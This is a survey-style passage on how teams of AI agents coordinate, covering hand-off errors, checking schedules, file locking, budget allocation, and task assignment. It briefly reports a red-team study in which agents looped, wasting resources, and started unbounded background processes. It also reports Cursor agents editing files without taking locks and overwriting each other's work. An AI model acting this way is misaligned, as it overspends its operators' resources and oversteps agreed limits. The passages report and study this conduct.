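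The lead agent took back a stalled subtask in 36% of trials and ordered a check in 19%. Trials with checks took 18.1 rounds on average, compared with 8.1 for those that finished without one. Mieczkowski and colleagues take this to suggest that lead agents order checks when the work is difficult. That may be right, but checks also add work, so they could have caused part of the difference.

The results are limited to tasks with natural boundaries between subtasks, and drawing up the graph may take more work than it saves on a short job. The graph also depends on what subagents report. Subagents are instructed not to mark a subtask as done while tests are failing, but once they mark it, the next subtask can begin. A team can therefore complete the subtasks in the right order and still pass on a result that the next subagent misunderstands.

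### Messages without an enforced format

When two ordinary programs exchange data, the receiver can reject a message that has a word where a number should be. But AI agents mostly send each other text in natural language. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a system can't count on messages arriving in the expected form, only on most of them coming close. It can check each message after it arrives and ask the sender to try again if the form is wrong.

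Formatting errors used to be common. *MASLab* (2025) examines the AgentVerse framework running on a fairly small language model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 53% of its incorrect outputs on a broad knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. The researchers had picked this as an unusually bad case, and software can at least detect such errors.

Errors of meaning are harder to detect. A message in a conventional system is either right or wrong, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that meaning can shift a little with each exchange between language models, even when no single message contains an obvious mistake. Suppose A writes that prices exclude tax, except for older customers whose contracts quote prices with tax included. The lead agent shortens this to "prices exclude tax" when it briefs B. B then writes code that adds tax to every price, and C tests that it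 does. Each agent has followed the previous message reasonably well, but the older customers pay tax twice. A format check would not have caught this, because every message had the right form.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute many of the failures in MAST's verification group to the lack of enforced formats. They argue this without measuring how far meanings drift. Their experiment tested whether the way AI agents work together affects the result when all the agents have the same information. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, with the same tools and prompt template, and gave each of five arrangements 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The answers became known only after the model's training data ended, and web search was off.

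They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of research, analysis and forecast | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Independent forecasts, then combined | 0.159 | 15,362 |
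| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 15,113 |
| Market price, for comparison | 0.152 | |

None of the differences in accuracy between arrangements was statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to distinguish discussion until agreement from the other arrangements, and up to about 2,500 for most of the remaining pairs. The pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as independent forecasts, largely because each stage had to read the earlier stages' output. It was not measurably more accurate on these questions. However, the AI agents could all see the market's price history and had little to add to it, so dividing the work could do little to improve their forecasts.

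They had also published a prediction for each of the five arrangements in advance, and they count three as correct. That count is generous, because for discussion until agreement they predicted a very low calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen), measured relative to the point on which the AI agents agree. They found the highest error of the five.

A hand-off did go wrong on one question, which was whether the Bills, an American football team, would win a game by more than 7.5 points. Four arrangements had no evidence and answered 50%, while the pipeline answered 25%. The Bills did win by that much. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that the pipeline's earlier stages wrote an analysis containing no real evidence, and the last stage treated it as evidence. They chose this case because the arrangements disagreed so much, so it illustrates the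 failure but doesn't show how common it is.

### Fit without agreed conventions

B can also make a mistake because A and B each assumed something was obvious and nobody wrote it down. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small games in which language models must work with a partner without arranging anything beforehand.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a point or less. If both knew that the light meant "cat", they would always earn 10. But it could just as well mean "dog", and if they have to guess the convention,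 they earn nothing on average. Alice's best choice is then to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

Many models used the light anyway. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with another copy of itself, the pair averaged −0.75 points and failed in 53% of games. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points and failed in 9%. In a game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" to avoid losing points by removing the wall, though it noted that there was no real reason to prefer this meaning. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "dog" to be the natural meaning. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse, reducing how often it removed the wall from about 75% of cases to about 5%.

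Newer models don't reliably do better. At the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of cases, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%. More reasoning helped all three, and Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at the lowest setting. But more reasoning lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues observed that small models more often hallucinated a shared convention when they reasoned more.

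Removing the wall is similar to A writing B a full explanation of the address fields. It takes extra effort, and A may be tempted to skip it and rely on a reading that seems natural. The comparison is imperfect because the players could not send each other free messages, whereas B can ask A what "price" means. Asking would prevent many of these failures, but B has to realise that the word is ambiguous, and models in the game often treated an arbitrary choice as the obvious one.

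Hayler and colleagues also gave both players the same short written principle, telling them to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 then removed the wall every time. Across nine games, the principle reduced Grok's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five. But it made the models too cautious in a ten-round game where partners had time to develop a convention. Grok's average fell from 96 points to 50 because it kept giving up points for certainty.

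A lead agent that knows the project usually does better to settle the particular convention, for instance by telling both A and B that "price" excludes tax. This is standardisation, the first mechanism Malone and Crowston list for usability. It resolves the ambiguities the lead agent anticipates, and checks have to catch the rest.

### How often to check

Checking every result is the safest way to catch a misreading, but it takes a lot of work, particularly if a person has to do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models when to check less often. In the model, a firm's work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or an AI system can do it and a person then checks the result. The firm can also chain several adjacent steps, in which case the AI system does them all and a person checks only the last output. If the output fails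 the check, the AI system repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

If the AI system completes each step correctly with probability q and failures are independent, a chain of three steps succeeds with probability q³ and needs 1/q³ attempts on average. Adding a step requires no extra check per attempt, but it makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

Demirer and colleagues assume that only the person's time costs anything. In an example that is not theirs, suppose a task has three steps, running a step costs 1, a check costs 5, and the AI agent reruns the work after every failed check. If q is the chance that the agent gets a step right, the expected cost is 3 × (1 + 5)/q with a check after each step and (3 + 5)/q³ with one check at the end.

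| Success rate per step | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 11 |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 36 | 64 |

When steps are reliable, a single check at the end costs little more than half as much as checking after each step. When the success rate is below two-thirds, the single check costs more, because the AI agent keeps repeating good work along with bad.

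Chaining can also change who should do a step. In an example by Demirer and colleagues, a person needs 25 units of time for the first of three steps, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. Checking one AI attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units, and AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, for an expected total of 35.4 units. But if AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, the expected time falls to 15.6. Although AI usually fails at the second step, giving that step to the person would break the chain, and the person would again have to spend at least 25 units doing or checking the first step.

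The order of steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the firm's cheapest option is to use no AI, at a cost of 28. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the cost falls to about 24. A lead agent splitting a task could likewise keep together the parts that it can trust subagents with.

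Demirer and colleagues studied records of business processes and occupations and found patterns that fit the model. Steps done by AI tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. They had to use a language model to work out the order of tasks in the occupations, but they found similar results for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The patterns can't show that firms chain steps together to reduce the number of checks.

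The model assumes that the final check catches every error and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that adding a little checking time per step would not change the logic. Missed errors are a more serious problem. Someone who looks over a few invoices may not notice that older customers have paid tax twice, and the chain then counts as a success.

Assuming that failures are independent is also a strong assumption when the problem is in a hand-off. Rerunning agent B helps if B made a random slip, because B probably won't repeat it. But if B misread agent A's note because it was ambiguous, B will get the same note on the rerun and may well misread it again. The lead agent then has to rewrite the note, so it needs to know which step went wrong, and this is harder to tell from a single check at the end.

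## Sharing budgets and files, and when agents need not coordinate

The subagents in the billing project pass results to one another and also share a repository and a token budget. Sharing files is mostly a matter of timing, but tokens get used up, so someone has to decide how many each subagent gets.

### Locks, turns and separate copies

The simplest way to protect a file is a lock. An AI agent marks the file as taken, changes it and removes the mark, and anyone else who needs the file waits. Taking turns works similarly, except that the lead agent sets the order in advance. Both methods prevent simultaneous changes but make others wait, and an AI agent that never releases its lock blocks everyone else who needs the file.

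AI agents don't have to wait for each other if each works on its own copy of the repository and later merges its changes into the common version. Programmers usually do this with Git, a version control system that stores each set of changes as a "commit" and can combine commits automatically if they affect different lines. If two agents have changed the same lines, there is a merge conflict after both have done the work, and somebody has to choose between the versions or rewrite them.

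Optimistic concurrency control lets everyone read a file freely, but a write fails if the file has changed since the writer last read it. In the earlier example of a bank account holding $100, the process adding $30 would fail to write its result because the balance had risen to $120. It would then read the balance again and write $150.

The lead agent can also give each subagent a fixed share of the files, for example the database folder to A and the invoicing folder to B. The subagents then can't edit the same file, but neither can make a change that requires editing both folders.

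### Sixteen AI agents and one compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a large test in which 16 AI agents, each a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no lead agent, and their compiler had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

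Each AI agent had its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to pick something else. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. According to course slides from UT Austin, the design also works with any other way of claiming tasks that prevents two claims to the same task from both succeeding, and with any other way of keeping the agents' files separate.

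Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found the AI agents could usually resolve them. The arrangement worked well as long as the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the compiler had to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

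Carlini solved this by dividing the task with a new test program, which compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the files that the new compiler had handled, so different AI agents could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding those took an additional search. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in usage fees, the team had a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build Linux for three types of processor. For one of them, it still used GCC for one part of the start-up code.

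### Cursor's locks and what replaced them

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried to run hundreds of AI agents on one project. Lin explains in the January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents started as equals who coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock was supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task.

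AI agents sharing a file held its lock for too long or never released it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when everything worked correctly, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more robust. But the AI agents kept making small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which Lin attributes to the lack of a hierarchy. In the next version, planners explored the code and created tasks, while each worker completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator, an AI agent that handled quality control and conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. With planners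 and workers, the system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin reports that hundreds of workers changed the same version of the code with few conflicts.

Locks probably worked better for Carlini because each task had its own claim file. Two agents interfered only if they tried to claim the same task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to update one list. Carlini also used fewer agents. Neither company compared the two designs directly, so this explanation is a guess.

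The low number of conflicts didn't last. Later in 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared the old system with a revised one on the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. In the runs with the language model Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it in its second hour. One file, which 1,173 different agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of them. The revised system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and no more than 47 in any one file.

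Cursor had made several changes. It had replaced Git, whose locks Lin considers too coarse for hundreds of AI agents, with its own version control system. When two workers' changes conflicted, a neutral third AI agent merged them, because the workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. When a worker reported that a file had grown too large, the system blocked changes to it until another AI agent had split it up. Planners also had to make sure that the same design question was not settled separately in two parts of the project. In the old run they had created three separate packages for SQL, the database query language.

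These figures come from the company that built both systems, and they compare whole systems, so they can't show how much any one change helped. They do show that activity is a poor measure of progress. The old system made commits about 70 times as fast as the new one, but it got stuck, while the new one reached 80% on a large set of database tests in four hours.

### Spending that nobody stops

Money, by contrast, needs limits because AI agents may keep spending when the work no longer progresses. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers used AI agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran around the clock and had email accounts, a chat service, stored files and full access to a command line. One of the paper's eleven main case studies covers agents wasting resources in a loop.

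Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen call it an infinite discussion among AI agents. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same study for a less visible kind of waste, in which AI agents may start background processes without a clear condition for ending them. The researchers were looking for failures, so their study shows that such waste happens but not how often.

Many providers respond with usage limits, but according to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, a limit that cuts an AI agent off mid-task wastes the tokens the agent has already used. A limit on the whole project also does not specify how to divide the money. If A uses most of it to perfect the database, B may have too little left to write the invoicing code.

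### Adding qualities and multiplying them

Suppose the lead agent has 100 units to spend, x on A's database and y on B's code. The quality of the database is 2√x and that of the code is √y, so each additional unit improves the work less than the one before.

If the quality of the whole project is the sum of the two, the lead agent has to maximise 2√x + √y. A little more spending on the database raises the total at a rate of 1/√x, and a little more on the code at a rate of 1/(2√y). As long as one rate is higher, moving money to that part improves the result, so at the best split they are equal:

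1/√x = 1/(2√y), which gives √x = 2√y and therefore x = 4y.

With 100 units in total, the database gets 80 and the code gets 20.

If the qualities multiply, the result is 2√x × √y = 2√(xy). The factor of 2 now doubles the result of every split, so it no longer favours the database. The lead agent only has to make xy as large as possible, and because x and y add up to 100, that means giving 50 to each.

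| Split | Qualities added | Qualities multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 22.4 | 80 |
| 50/50 | 21.2 | 100 |

Adding the values of the parts makes sense when each part is useful on its own, as with two reports on different markets. For the billing program, it is better to multiply them, because even excellent invoicing code produces bad invoices from a bad database. The lead agent therefore has to know how the parts combine as well as how quickly each one improves.

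### Letting an algorithm divide the budget

In a real project, nobody knows the curves. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses a language model to estimate them and an ordinary algorithm for the calculation. For each phase of a project, the model estimates the phase's potential quality and how many tokens it would take to reach about 50% and about 90% of it. ZEBRA then fits the curve a(1 − e^(−bx)), where x is the spending, a is the highest quality the phase can reach, and b determines how quickly quality approaches a as spending increases.

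When the qualities are added up, the algorithm uses the same rule as in the example above. It picks a rate of return and gives each phase money until the next dollar would return just that rate. A phase gets nothing if even its first dollar would return less. If the total is over budget, the algorithm raises the rate and tries again, and if money is left over, it lowers the rate.

If an unfunded phase had a quality of zero, multiplying the phases' qualities would give zero, so the algorithm would have to fund every phase. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen therefore use 1 − ae^(−bx), which gives an unfunded phase a quality of 1 − a. The algorithm can then skip phases that contribute little.

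ZEBRA was tested on 150 programming problems, with phases for planning, breaking down the problem, writing the code and refining it. For comparison, a language model split the same budget directly. Budgets were 50% or 80% of what the project would spend without a limit, and each combination ran 15 times per problem. The table shows how much of the unlimited project's score each method preserved.

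| Budget | ZEBRA, adding | ZEBRA, multiplying | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 94.3% |

On easy problems, the multiplying version and the language model did not differ significantly. On medium problems with half the budget, the multiplying version succeeded in 62.7% of runs and the language model in 52.7%. The language model gave about half the money to refinement regardless of difficulty, while ZEBRA gave it 30% to 45% on easy problems and 60% to 66% on harder ones. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen supplied the language model with ZEBRA's curves and had it choose the split, scores were more than four points lower than when the algorithm chose. The model could estimate what each phase needed but was worse than the algorithm at turning those estimates into a budget.

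Simpler rules sometimes did as well. One divided the budget in proportion to what each phase spent in trial runs without a spending limit. It tied with the adding version and was only slightly worse than the multiplying version, but it requires doing those trial runs first. On a set of factual questions answered in three phases, splitting the budget equally worked as well as ZEBRA, whose average split was close to equal.

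The results also leave out the cost of estimating the curves, which was about a third of the budget at the 50% level. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen deducted this cost from the same budget, ZEBRA remained ahead at the 80% level, but at 50% its advantage on the factual questions was no longer significant. These tasks cost only a cent or two each, so the estimate would take a much smaller share of a large project's budget. The language model's split also left 30% of its budget unspent, compared with 20% for ZEBRA. ZEBRA scored higher per dollar spent only with the multiplying version at the 50% level. Its main advantage was therefore that it used more of the available money and allocated it better.

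### When new information can only add

ZEBRA sets each phase's share of the budget before work begins, which removes the need to negotiate over money between phases later. This raises the question of when AI agents need to coordinate at all to produce a correct result.

James Thompson called interdependence pooled when units only contribute to the same whole, sequential when they work one after another, and reciprocal when they pass work back and forth.

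The CALM theorem ("Consistency As Logical Monotonicity"), a computer science result about groups of connected computers, states that a computation can run correctly without coordination if and only if its specification is monotonic, meaning that new information never forces anyone to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Suppose A, B and C each report the bugs they find. The list of bugs only grows, and it ends up the same whatever order the reports arrive in. But the next report may disprove the conclusion "there are no bugs", so A, B and C have to coordinate to make sure that no one draws it before all three have finished.

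*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) connects the two ideas in its Thompson-CALM Bridge Theorem. Pooled work is monotonic because each contribution can only grow and the contributions merge without conflict. Sequential work is also monotonic if information arrives in the right order. If every stage only builds on what it receives, more input to the first stage can't invalidate the final output.

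Reciprocal work requires coordination only when the feedback is retractive, meaning that it makes someone revise or replace earlier work. For example, C's tests might lead A to change the address fields after B has used them. Additive feedback leaves earlier work valid, as when C attaches a note to B's code explaining an unusual case. Ju defines "additive" by what remains true, so changing "at least 5" to "at least 6" is additive because "at least 5" still holds.

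A fixed budget makes work non-monotonic even if nobody gives feedback. If A and B share 100 units, A's plan to spend 60 is acceptable until B claims 50. Then one of them has to spend less.

Ju defines coordination as enforcing an order or making AI agents synchronise to avoid inconsistent results. Malone and Crowston's definition is broader, and also covers a lead agent splitting up the task or telling one agent that another has finished. Ju shows when AI agents can work without consulting each other, but somebody still has to organise the work.

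The theorem also depends heavily on its definitions. Ju counts work as pooled only if each part is monotonic and the parts can always merge, so it's not surprising that the whole is monotonic. The hard part is showing that a real task fits the definition. The theorem assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which isn't generally true of language models.

### How much coordination could be avoided

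Ju also calculates how much a firm would overspend if it coordinated every task. Suppose it has n tasks, and a fraction f of them need coordination. A task costs 1 without coordination and c with it.

Coordinating everything costs nc. Coordinating only where necessary costs n(1 − f) for the tasks that don't need it and nfc for those that do. The difference is

nc − n(1 − f) − nfc = n(1 − f)(c − 1).

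Dividing by the original cost, nc, gives the avoidable share of spending:

T = (1 − f)(c − 1)/c.

In Ju's simulations, coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as uncoordinated ones. If 26% of tasks need coordination, then T, the share of tokens saved by coordinating only those tasks instead of all of them, is about 42% (0.74 × 1.3/2.3) at the low end of that range and about 57% (0.74 × 3.4/4.4) at the high end.

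T is an upper limit because it assumes the firm coordinates every task to the same degree. Real firms already use cheaper methods, such as routines and standards, for much of their work. The high value of c also comes from a production-scheduling task that needs coordination, while the savings come from tasks that don't. Across the six tasks that don't need it, coordination multiplied token use by about 2.9 on average, which would put T at about 48%.

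### Workflows and occupations

The 26% figure comes from 65 workflows in the American Productivity & Quality Center's standard list of business processes. Ju classified them himself, assuming teams of two to five. He found that 39 needed no coordination and another 9 needed only the right order, or 74% in total. The other 17 all involved dividing a limited resource, such as a budget, staff or production capacity. All four workflows in risk and compliance were monotonic, compared with four of seven in finance.

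He then had GPT-4.1 mini classify 13,417 tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations. It labelled 42% as monotonic, from 32% in management to 52% in the sciences. With f at 58%, the avoidable share falls to between 24% and 32%.

The second figure is less certain. O*NET describes what one worker does, so the model had to infer how a team would divide each task. Ju had checked the model's labels against his own only on the 65 workflows, where they agreed in at least 95% of cases. In every disagreement, the model's label indicated a need for coordination and Ju's did not. Nobody checked the labels for the occupational tasks by hand, but if the model made the same kind of error there, 42% is too low.

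### Ten simulated tasks

Ju also ran ten tasks with AI agents on three language models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition, a lead agent assigned the work, passed on results and resolved conflicts. In the other, each agent saw only its own part, plus the previous stage's output if the task was sequential, and a program joined the results. Each combination ran ten times.

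Without coordination, the four pooled tasks always succeeded, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed one in ten runs of a marketing task. One of the two sequential tasks also always succeeded. The other, which passed customer-support cases up through three levels, succeeded in 100% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini, 60% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ju attributes the failures to differences in the models' capability. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4.1 mini isn't the most capable of the three, and it also judged the results.

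The remaining four tasks involved limited resources, and they failed in all 120 uncoordinated runs. Coordination made most of them succeed. But the design of these tasks made failure nearly certain without coordination. In one, five divisions requested money from a budget of $50 million, and in another, five departments requested staff from a total of 25 positions. None of the AI agents could see the others' requests, so nothing kept the total within the limit.

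The pooled tasks were easy to pass for the opposite reason. A company strategy, for instance, counted as valid if it covered four named topics and gave each an objective and at least one initiative. The simulations illustrate Ju's distinction clearly, but they provide little evidence about the less obvious cases in which a lead agent would need his advice.

### How the division of work changes the answer

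Ju re-examined ten of the 65 workflows, changing one assumption about how each was organised. In three of them, this changed whether coordination was needed. A product review that had only required steps to happen in the right order became non-monotonic, and so needed coordination, once later reviewers could reject earlier specifications. The other two stopped needing coordination because Ju divided the shared resource in advance. Divisions with fixed budgets no longer competed for investment money, and regions with their own technicians no longer competed for staff.

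Whether a task needs coordination is therefore partly the designer's choice. Carlini made a similar choice when he divided the kernel's files between two compilers so that the AI agents could work on different bugs. When a designer divides a budget in advance, one part may run out of money while another has some left over. This makes a good estimate of each part's needs, which ZEBRA tries to provide, more valuable.

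CALM deals only with correctness. Several AI agents can produce valid sections of a manual that repeat each other or differ in style, and a firm may reasonably have them coordinate to prevent that. Ju also notes that mistaking an independent task for a dependent one only wastes tokens on coordination, while the opposite mistake can make the result wrong. The most dangerous tasks, in his view, look independent but contain an unstated requirement. For example, two subagents writing separate billing reports may seem to need no coordination, but one could include tax in its prices while the other leaves it out.

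## Deciding which agent does which task

Even a task that needs no coordination once it starts has to be assigned to an agent. To allocate the subagents' time, the lead agent can give B the invoicing code directly or let several candidates compete for it.

### The contract net

Reid Smith worked out a bidding procedure for networks of computers in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). Any computer with a task to hand out becomes that task's manager, and the others are possible contractors.

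In the billing project, the lead agent would announce the invoicing task with a short description, the abilities a bidder must have, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Each suitable agent that is free compares the announcement with any others it has received and bids for the task it prefers. A bidder might say that it has worked with this database before and expects to need 40,000 tokens. The lead agent then awards the task to the best bidder, which does the work and sends back the result. A winner can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager as well as a contractor.

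In *Frameworks for Cooperation in Distributed Problem Solving* (1981), Smith and Randall Davis called the selection mutual because candidates choose which announcements to answer and the manager chooses among the bids. Nobody has to know beforehand who is free or who is good at what. However, the computers in these networks shared a goal, so Smith did not have to worry about false bids.

With m candidates, the lead agent sends m announcements and receives up to m bids. The award and the result add one message each, so the total is at most 2m + 2, or 22 with ten candidates. A broker that already knows the candidates needs only four messages, regardless of m: the lead agent's request, the assignment, the result, and the broker's delivery of that result to the lead agent. The broker's knowledge has to be current, but the broker learns who is busy from the assignments and results that pass through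 it. Smith's protocol could also use fewer messages, since a manager could send the announcement only to likely candidates or award the task directly.

For language models, the length of the messages matters more than their number. Suppose an announcement takes 2,000 tokens and a bid takes 300. Ten candidates read 20,000 tokens and write 3,000, and the lead agent reads those 3,000, for a total of 26,000 tokens before any agent starts on the code. If the task takes 500,000 tokens, bidding adds about 5% and is worthwhile when choosing the best candidate over a typical one saves more than that. If the task takes 20,000 tokens, bidding uses more tokens than the task does.

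### Four ways to organise the same work

*A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (Malone, 1986) compares bidding and brokers with two kinds of hierarchy. Malone published the model the following year in *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*. *Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures* (Malone and Stephen Smith, 1988) ranks the same four structures, mainly using the mathematics of queues.

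The structures differ in who decides which tasks to do for a product (the product decision) and who decides which actor does each task (the functional decision). For example, a firm might have three software products and twelve AI agents, with three agents each for design, coding, testing and documentation.

- In a product hierarchy, each product has a manager and its own four AI agents. Malone's example is General Motors, where the Chevrolet division had its own engineers and designed its own cars.
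- In a functional hierarchy, one central office decides on the tasks for all three products. A manager for each type of work, such as testing, gives each task to one of the three AI agents of that type.
- In a centralised market, each product manager decides on the tasks for one product, but asks a broker for each type of work to find an AI agent.
- In a decentralised market, the product managers approach the candidates themselves, much as in the contract net.

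Malone measured coordination costs by the smallest number of communication links and messages needed to assign tasks. Counting messages up to the delivery of the result, the imaginary firm would need the following:

| Structure | Links | Messages per task | Worst effect of losing one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | 12 | 2 | One product stops |
| Functional hierarchy | 16 | 4 | Everything stops, if the central office fails |
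| Centralised market | 24 | 4 | One type of work stops for all products, if its broker fails |
| Decentralised market | 36 | 8 | One product stops, if its manager fails |

The last column shows what Malone called vulnerability costs, the losses a firm suffers before it can adapt to a change. He measured them by the expected cost of failures. Losing a single coder stops a product in the product hierarchy, while in the other three structures another coder can take over.

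Production costs depend on how much capacity the firm needs and how long tasks wait. Suppose coding tasks arrive at random, take an hour on average and keep each coder busy 80% of the time. If every product has its own coder, a task waits four hours on average before anyone starts it. If the three coders share all the tasks, the average wait falls to just over one hour, because no coder is idle while a task is waiting. The firm has to weigh this reduction in production costs against the higher coordination costs of sharing.

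To keep the comparison fair, Malone assumed that all the structures make the same products with the same tasks, and that actors cost the same to run. Tasks differ only in their type and how long they take, so no tester is better than another. Within a product, one task can lead to the next, but tasks for different products affect each other only by competing for the same actors. The model leaves out work that goes back and forth and actors with interests of their own.

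Malone compared this simplification to a physicist's "frictionless plane" and checked the results against earlier research on organisational design and a century of change in American business. He found them consistent with a surprising range of observations. This supports the model, but less strongly than a successful prediction would, because he knew the history before he built it. A 1992 reply, *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, objected to the measure of vulnerability and proposed adding the opportunities that a firm misses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to a change in the market.

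### Paying the second-lowest price

The models count the messages needed for bidding but assume the bids are honest. An auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961 gives bidders a reason to be honest. In the version for buying a service, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the buyer pays them the amount of the second-lowest bid.

Suppose three candidates could write the invoicing code at costs of 20, 30 and 45. If they all bid their costs, the cheapest wins, is paid the second-lowest bid of 30, and gains 10. It would also have been paid 30 if it had bid 10 or 29, because its own bid affects only whether it wins. If it had bid 35, it would have lost the job. The candidate whose cost is 30 could win only by bidding less than 20, and would then be paid 20 for work that costs it 30.

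The argument works for any numbers. An agent with cost c that wins is paid the lowest rival bid, b, and gains b − c. It therefore wants to win when b is above c and lose when b is below c. Bidding exactly c does this whatever the others bid.

If the lead agent paid the winner its own bid instead, the cheapest candidate would try to bid just under 30. It would have to guess the others' costs, and if it guessed too high, the job would go to a more expensive candidate. The second-price rule avoids this, but the firm still pays 30 for work that costs 20 because it doesn't know the candidates' costs.

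Honest bidding depends on several conditions:

- Each candidate has to know its own cost, which fails if AI agents misjudge their ability.
- The results have to be equally good. Otherwise the cheapest candidate may simply be the most careless.
- The candidates have to bid separately. If one provider runs both the candidate that costs 20 and the one that costs 30, it can withdraw the second and receive 45 instead of 30.
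- The buyer has to keep to the rule. A lead agent that could invent a rival bid of 21 would pay 21.
- Payment has to matter to whoever decides on the bid.

AI agents may not meet the condition of separate bidding, because candidates that look independent may run on the same provider's model. An auction is unnecessary if the lead agent starts all the subagents itself, because the subagents have no money of their own to gain and the lead agent can estimate their costs from token prices and past jobs. Bidding makes more sense when several companies offer AI agents and know their costs better than the firm does.

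### Five kinds of team on six benchmarks

However it assigns tasks, a firm first has to know whether several AI agents do better than one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent that hands out work, checks it and combines it. In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets subagents exchange some messages directly.

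The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five structures had the same tools and prompts, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for having no teammates. The table shows how the teams' average success rates differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of its rate.

| Task | Single AI agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
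|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the single AI agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. Independent teams did about as well, and centralised teams did 19% worse. Hybrid teams did better than other teams on Minecraft and software repair, but still worse than a single agent. Averaged over all the results, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference (−0.3%).

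Kim and colleagues looked at records of the work to explain the contrast. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single AI agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two subagents were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could see the inventory. But in financial analysis, one subagent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, before the lead agent combined their findings.

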